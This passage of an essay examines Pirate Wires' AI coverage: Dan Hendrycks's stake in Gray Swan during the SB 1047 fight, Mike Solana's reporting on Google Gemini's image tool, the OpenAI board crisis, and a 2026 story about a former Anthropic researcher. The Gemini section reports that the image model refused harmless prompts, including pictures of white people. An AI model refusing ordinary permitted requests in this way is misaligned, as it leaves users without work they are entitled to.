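Hendrycks testified for the bill before a legislative committee on July 2, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch. Gorrell mentions the testimony and says that Gray Swan was then working "in stealth mode", but he doesn't address the more serious question of whether Hendrycks told the legislators about his company. The committee would have had little chance of learning about his stake unless he disclosed it, and if he did, much of the case against him fails.

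Gorrell also didn't mention that Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though Semafor had reported it in June. Hendrycks told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. Goldman reported that in November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, a Founders Fund investment, for $12 a year and no equity. Since he turned down pay like this, he probably wasn't writing laws to get rich. But it also shows he understood why an advocate for AI safety shouldn't own shares in an AI company, which makes his stake in Gray Swan harder to excuse.

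### What supporters of the bill made of it

After the veto, Alexander wrote that people thought of Hendrycks as "incorruptible" because he had given up shares in an AI company worth roughly $20 million when "trolls" used them to question his motives.

The figure is wrong, as Alexander acknowledged in a footnote after readers objected. The Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Alexander had confused the two, which made Hendrycks's response to his critics look far more costly than it was. Alexander was also open that his account was one-sided, since most of it came from anonymous supporters of the bill.

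Some of his readers didn't accept "trolls" either. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one who seems to have thought some AI regulation necessary wrote that the critics might simply have been "pointing out that yes, there is a conflict of interest here", and asked for evidence that they had only wanted to cause trouble. Another, who opposed the bill, wrote that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then divested. A few comments on one blog are poor evidence of what most people in AI safety thought, but they show that the complaint made sense to some readers who had no connection to Pirate Wires.

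A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who usually disagreed with the center, made the milder suggestion that it disclose any staff involvement in the bill when writing about it. The reader had the impression that some staff were involved, but had only skimmed the newsletter issue and acknowledged that the disclosure might be there.

In August, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, defended Hendrycks as "a world class researcher" to listeners who knew him only from the policy fight. He pointed to Hendrycks's work on safeguards that users can't easily remove from open models. Labenz's defense is a fair reply to anyone who thought Hendrycks was just a lobbyist, but it doesn't address whether he should have owned part of Gray Swan.

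These people did engage with Pirate Wires' writers. Labenz had Ball on his show twice to debate the bill with Calvin. After the veto, Ball wrote that the AI safety movement was a "long-term friend" of technological progress, and Alexander replied that he respected Ball's "spirit of cooperation". Alexander was far more patient with a policy argument than with questions about an ally's finances.

### Whether the conflict discredits the bill

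Ball concluded from the affair that potential conflicts emerge easily when one person pursues research, public policy and startups at once. Gorrell's headline makes a much stronger claim, placing the conflict "at the heart" of the bill.

The argument for taking the conflict that seriously is that legislators can't check everything their experts tell them. If an expert stands to gain from a requirement, his advice that it is necessary deserves less weight, and legislators can't tell from the bill's text how his interest shaped it. This is a good reason to look harder at the provisions on testing and audits, but not to reject them, because outside experts with nothing to gain could assess them too.

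The later history of the audits also counts against Gorrell's headline. The amendments that brought mandatory audits forward by two years came in August, after Hendrycks had agreed to divest, so his shares can't explain that change. He may still have wanted it for other reasons, but audits clearly had support that didn't depend on his profiting from them.

Opponents of the bill also had financial interests. Alexander quoted a complaint that Fei-Fei Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill. According to the complaint, neither Fortune, which published her article against the bill, nor the members of Congress who cited her had mentioned this. Ball listed Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the "academic researchers" who opposed SB 1047, but mentioned neither her startup nor his job at Meta.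 Alexander thought Li's investors were worth raising but called the people who raised Hendrycks's shares trolls.

If a financial interest were enough to discredit a position on SB 1047, it would discredit much of the opposition as well as the bill. Better remedies are disclosure and, for someone helping to write the law, divestment. Hendrycks should have given up his stake before he began campaigning. Pirate Wires also had an interest to disclose, since Solana's employer owned shares in OpenAI, but Gorrell's story doesn't mention it.

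## Reporting from inside AI companies

Gorrell built the Hendrycks story from public material. A few months earlier, in March 2024, Solana had published *Google's Culture of Fear*, Pirate Wires' main AI story based on inside sources. He tried to explain why Google's Gemini app drew women and people of color when users asked for Vikings, popes or Nazis, and sometimes refused to draw white people. He concluded that nobody was running Google and that a diversity bureaucracy had filled the gap.

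The most valuable part of the story is Solana's description of how the image tool worked, which is consistent with Google's public explanation and more detailed. His picture of the whole company is less reliable because it came from people who had volunteered to talk to him, and because Google recovered under the chief executive they had complained about.

### Sources and leaks

Pirate Wires (2024) published Solana's first post about the images on February 21. He had ignored the story because he was tired of articles by writers who tricked chatbots into saying something alarming. When he looked more closely, the screenshots were so extreme that he assumed they were fake. He then ran a few queries himself and got similar results. In a Pirate Wires newsletter the next day, he asked anyone who worked at Google to get in touch.

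Solana says he talked to "a flood of Googlers" from management, engineering, sales, trust and safety, publicity and marketing. He names none of them and doesn't say how many there were. The only insider he names is Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google's investment arm, whose view he takes from a post on X.

People who answer an appeal in Pirate Wires probably dislike Google's diversity policies more than their colleagues do. This matters a lot for Solana's report that everyone he spoke with knew of a promotion made for reasons other than merit. It matters less for their account of how the software worked, since an engineer's politics is unlikely to affect how they describe the order of the steps. Solana acknowledged that most Google employees seemed happy.

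He also obtained screenshots of Google discouraging engineers from using phrases such as "build ninja" and "sanity check", and a January email announcing that the Greyglers, a group for employees over 40, would change their name because not everyone over 40 has gray hair. These documents are good evidence that Google policed language in petty ways, but they don't show how Google built Gemini.

The best-known leak was a message to staff from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Solana says Pirate Wires "revealed in full". Semafor probably published it first. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) ran the full text as a scoop on the evening of February 27, and Google confirmed it. The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024) credited Semafor the next day. Nork covered the email in the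 Pirate Wires newsletter that week without claiming it as a scoop. Solana may well have got his own copy from a source.

Solana called the message a "startling display of cowardice" because Pichai never said what had gone wrong. Pichai was vague about that, referring only to responses that had "offended our users and shown bias". But Solana doesn't mention that Pichai also promised to change how Google tested and launched products.

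### How the image tool worked

Solana describes a chain of models between the user's request and the finished picture:

1. A user asks Gemini for a picture, and the chat model recognizes what kind of request it is.
2. The chat model passes the request to a smaller language model, which rewrites it for diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat.
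3. The system checks the new prompts against content rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually turning random noise into an image, draws what the new prompts describe.
5. The system checks the pictures against the same rules and sends them to the user.

Earlier, during training, a third language model used Google's pages-long diversity "preamble" to produce artificial examples for training the smaller model. Google used LoRA, which adapts a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. Solana describes the diffusion model as doing the checks in steps 3 and 5 as well as the drawing. That is probably a simplification, since developers normally use separate filters for these checks.

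Solana calls all this the "safety" architecture, in quotation marks. "Safety" here means rules about what the app may draw and whom it should include, which are unrelated to the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

The design would explain the historical pictures. A rewriting model that adds a range of ethnicities to every request for a person will also add them to a request for a medieval pope, and the image model draws from the rewritten request. The design doesn't explain the refusals, because none of the content rules Solana lists would block an ordinary picture of a white family.

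Solana's most striking figure comes from an anonymous source "close to the safety architecture". Solana suggested to him that there were "three entire models all kind of designed for adding diversity" and that diversity might almost be the product. "Yes," the man replied, "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this." He didn't say who "we" were. Half would be unsurprising for the people who worked on the image tool's content rules, but very surprising for everyone working on Gemini, and one person's guess is far too little evidence for the broader claim.

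The phrase "three models" is Solana's, but by his own account the number is too high. The chat model answers every kind of question, so it shouldn't be counted. That leaves the rewriting model and the model that wrote its training examples, and the latter may have been an ordinary model with special instructions.

Solana's most serious claim about the launch is that the team knew about the problem beforehand. He attributes this to "people close to the project" but doesn't quote any warning or say who gave or ignored one. The summary at the top of the story says, without attribution, that Google knew.

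### Ideology or a botched launch

Google had explained what went wrong before Solana's story appeared. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. The first cause fits Solana's account well, since "tuning" could easily include a rewriting model. Raghavan didn't mention warnings before the launch, so he neither confirmed nor denied the claim that would embarrass Google most.

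Albergotti (2024), who reported Pichai's memo for Semafor, agreed with Solana that the controls around the model were at fault, but he rejected the idea that Google's progressive culture explained the failure. He argued that most AI companies adjust their models so that a request for a doctor or a banker doesn't always produce a white man. He thought Google had made a technical mistake and took the episode as a sign of how fast the company was now moving.

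Albergotti is right that the aim wasn't unique to Google. But that doesn't explain why Google's version failed so badly, or why nobody caught the problem by asking for a picture of a Viking. If Solana's sources are right about the warnings, someone chose to launch anyway. Solana believes that person was afraid to question a diversity policy, but his evidence doesn't show whether the reason was fear or just a deadline.

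Solana's argument is also less ideological than his subtitle, which refers to a "DEI hivemind" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He calls "woke lunacy" only a symptom and puts more weight on isolated teams and absent leadership. TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* similarly argued that the culture-war accounts give Google's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit".

About two weeks after Solana's story, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former Google employees for The Free Press in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*. David Kiferbaum, a business manager who left in 2023, described pressure to recruit minorities, and others said engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. These accounts support Solana's description of the company's culture, and Kiferbaum gave his name. They are not fully independent of Solana's reporting, because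 Maguire was again the most prominent interviewee. He had left in 2019, long before Gemini, so he couldn't have known how Google built the image tool.

Block and Reingold also printed a reply from Google Ventures, which called Maguire's claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". Solana's story includes no response from Google and doesn't say that he asked for one. Three months earlier, in *IBM's Racist Hiring Scandal*, he had told readers that he had contacted IBM for comment and was still waiting.

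### Google's recovery

Solana saw "no apparent sense of the existential challenge" at Google, "let alone a path to victory". One engineer compared Pichai to Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when it missed the smartphone boom. Another said Google could cut half its staff and "nothing would change". Solana thought the only hope was a "talented and ferocious manager" and expected co-founder Sergey Brin to step up.

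By late 2026 Google was one of the three leading AI developers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that couldn't ship good products would not have got there. Solana had listed Google's advantages, including enormous cash reserves and the DeepMind research lab, but he gave them too little weight.

He may have been right about Brin, whose recent involvement was one of the subjects Reuters asked Google about for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. But Pichai stayed, and in 2025 he gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the additional job of building Gemini into Google's products.

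Google's recovery doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong in March 2024, because the company changed soon afterward. In April, Pichai's *Building for our AI future* announced a reorganization meant to simplify decisions and speed up work, and included a section on responsible AI and another headed "Mission First". Google also fired employees who had occupied a manager's office to protest the war in Gaza. In *Mission Accomplished*, Solana was delighted that "someone at Google grew a spine". His sources may have described real faults that Google could fix, but the suggestion that it would need a new leader to do so hasn't held up.

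### The OpenAI board crisis

Solana's main piece on OpenAI, *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, is commentary on the firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The piece draws on The New York Times, public statements and other people's research into the board. Solana's only source of his own was a friend at another AI company, who summed up the choice as "decels vs Microsoft" and called it "insane". "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.

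He argued that a "decel cult" had taken over the board and tried to wreck the company to save the world from AI. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had documented links to organizations in or near effective altruism. They plausibly worried about AI, given those links, but the links don't show that this worry led them to fire Altman.

Solana even quotes evidence against his theory about AI doom. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision to fire Altman was not a response to anything related to the company's "safety" practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. Solana used this to mock the board for firing Altman over bad texting, but didn't mention that it conflicted with his theory. Lightcap wasn't on the board and may not have known its real reasons, but Solana had no better source.

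Solana was even more speculative in suggesting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, might have influenced the board. He cited little more than Yudkowsky's posts about the firing and a denial that he found suspicious. Solana also examined several directors' conflicts of interest without mentioning his own employer's financial interest in OpenAI.

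He ended by challenging his own side, asking why people who loved startups were cheering for Microsoft to control such a powerful technology and whether they had become a cult too.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In the same essay, Solana predicted that with Altman back in control, OpenAI's "censorship" would fade, "off will come the AI safety wheels", and Yudkowsky would scream at his god. Yudkowsky fears human extinction, and a chatbot that tells ruder jokes would not affect its likelihood. A few weeks later, Solana attacked Timnit Gebru and Gary Marcus together as "AI safety" people obsessed with status. Gebru is best known for research on bias in AI and fiercely criticizes effective altruism, so she is a poor example of the people Pirate Wires usually calls "doomers".

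The reported articles separate the two meanings much better. In his Google story, Solana never blames effective altruists for Gemini, and he distinguishes the Responsible AI team, which championed the diversity rules, from the more pragmatic Trust and Safety team. Friedman and Ball wrote about catastrophic risk without mentioning diversity.

There is a reasonable argument for connecting the two kinds of rules. The same companies write both, often with similar training methods, and a company that can't foresee black Nazis may not foresee worse failures. This supports testing safeguards more carefully, but not removing them.

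### Jacob Coxon and his publicists

Pirate Wires used inside sources again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI and became famous overnight. Pearl (2026) reported in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon had left before his shares vested, so he would not profit if his warning raised Anthropic's value.

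On September 24, Pirate Wires reported that Coxon, who had said he worked alone, was getting help from DEY., the public relations firm that represents Yudkowsky. Sources said the firm was booking his interviews, according to Pirate Wires' summary on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. One source "who had direct knowledge" said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent figure in AI safety, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

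This was new reporting, and the subject was newsworthy because Coxon's warning had alarmed Congress. Goertzel (2026) had already made the wider argument on September 15, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon belonged to an organized network with a media strategy, and Pirate Wires added the name of a firm.

The two claims about DEY. have very different implications. Someone who suddenly gets hundreds of interview requests might hire a publicist that week, and an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. Advance bookings for Soares, a claim that came from one anonymous source, would mean that the firm knew what was coming, which is much closer to a planned campaign. Smith (2026) spread the story on the conservative site RedState the next day in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, although Pirate Wires'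 summary cited only people, not "receipts".

Pirate Wires' record makes it harder to take such a source on trust. In June 2024 it reported that Donald Trump's team was launching a cryptocurrency token. Protos objected the next day, in *Pirate Wires’ Trump token reporting was irresponsible and lazy*, that Pirate Wires had never explained how it knew and that no other outlet had been able to confirm the story. In 2025 Pirate Wires alleged that pro-Palestinian users were manipulating Reddit in an organized way. Reddit, which had its own reputation to protect, investigated and found that nothing on that scale had occurred.

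The Coxon story also suited Founders Fund, which had invested in Anthropic that February, because it cast doubt on one of the company's critics. But Pirate Wires had mocked people like Coxon for years before that investment, so it had little need of a financial incentive to run the story.

The day after Pirate Wires' story, Johnston (2026) countered in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were, for their own reasons, promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. But he agreed that many well-funded groups were working to publicize AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.
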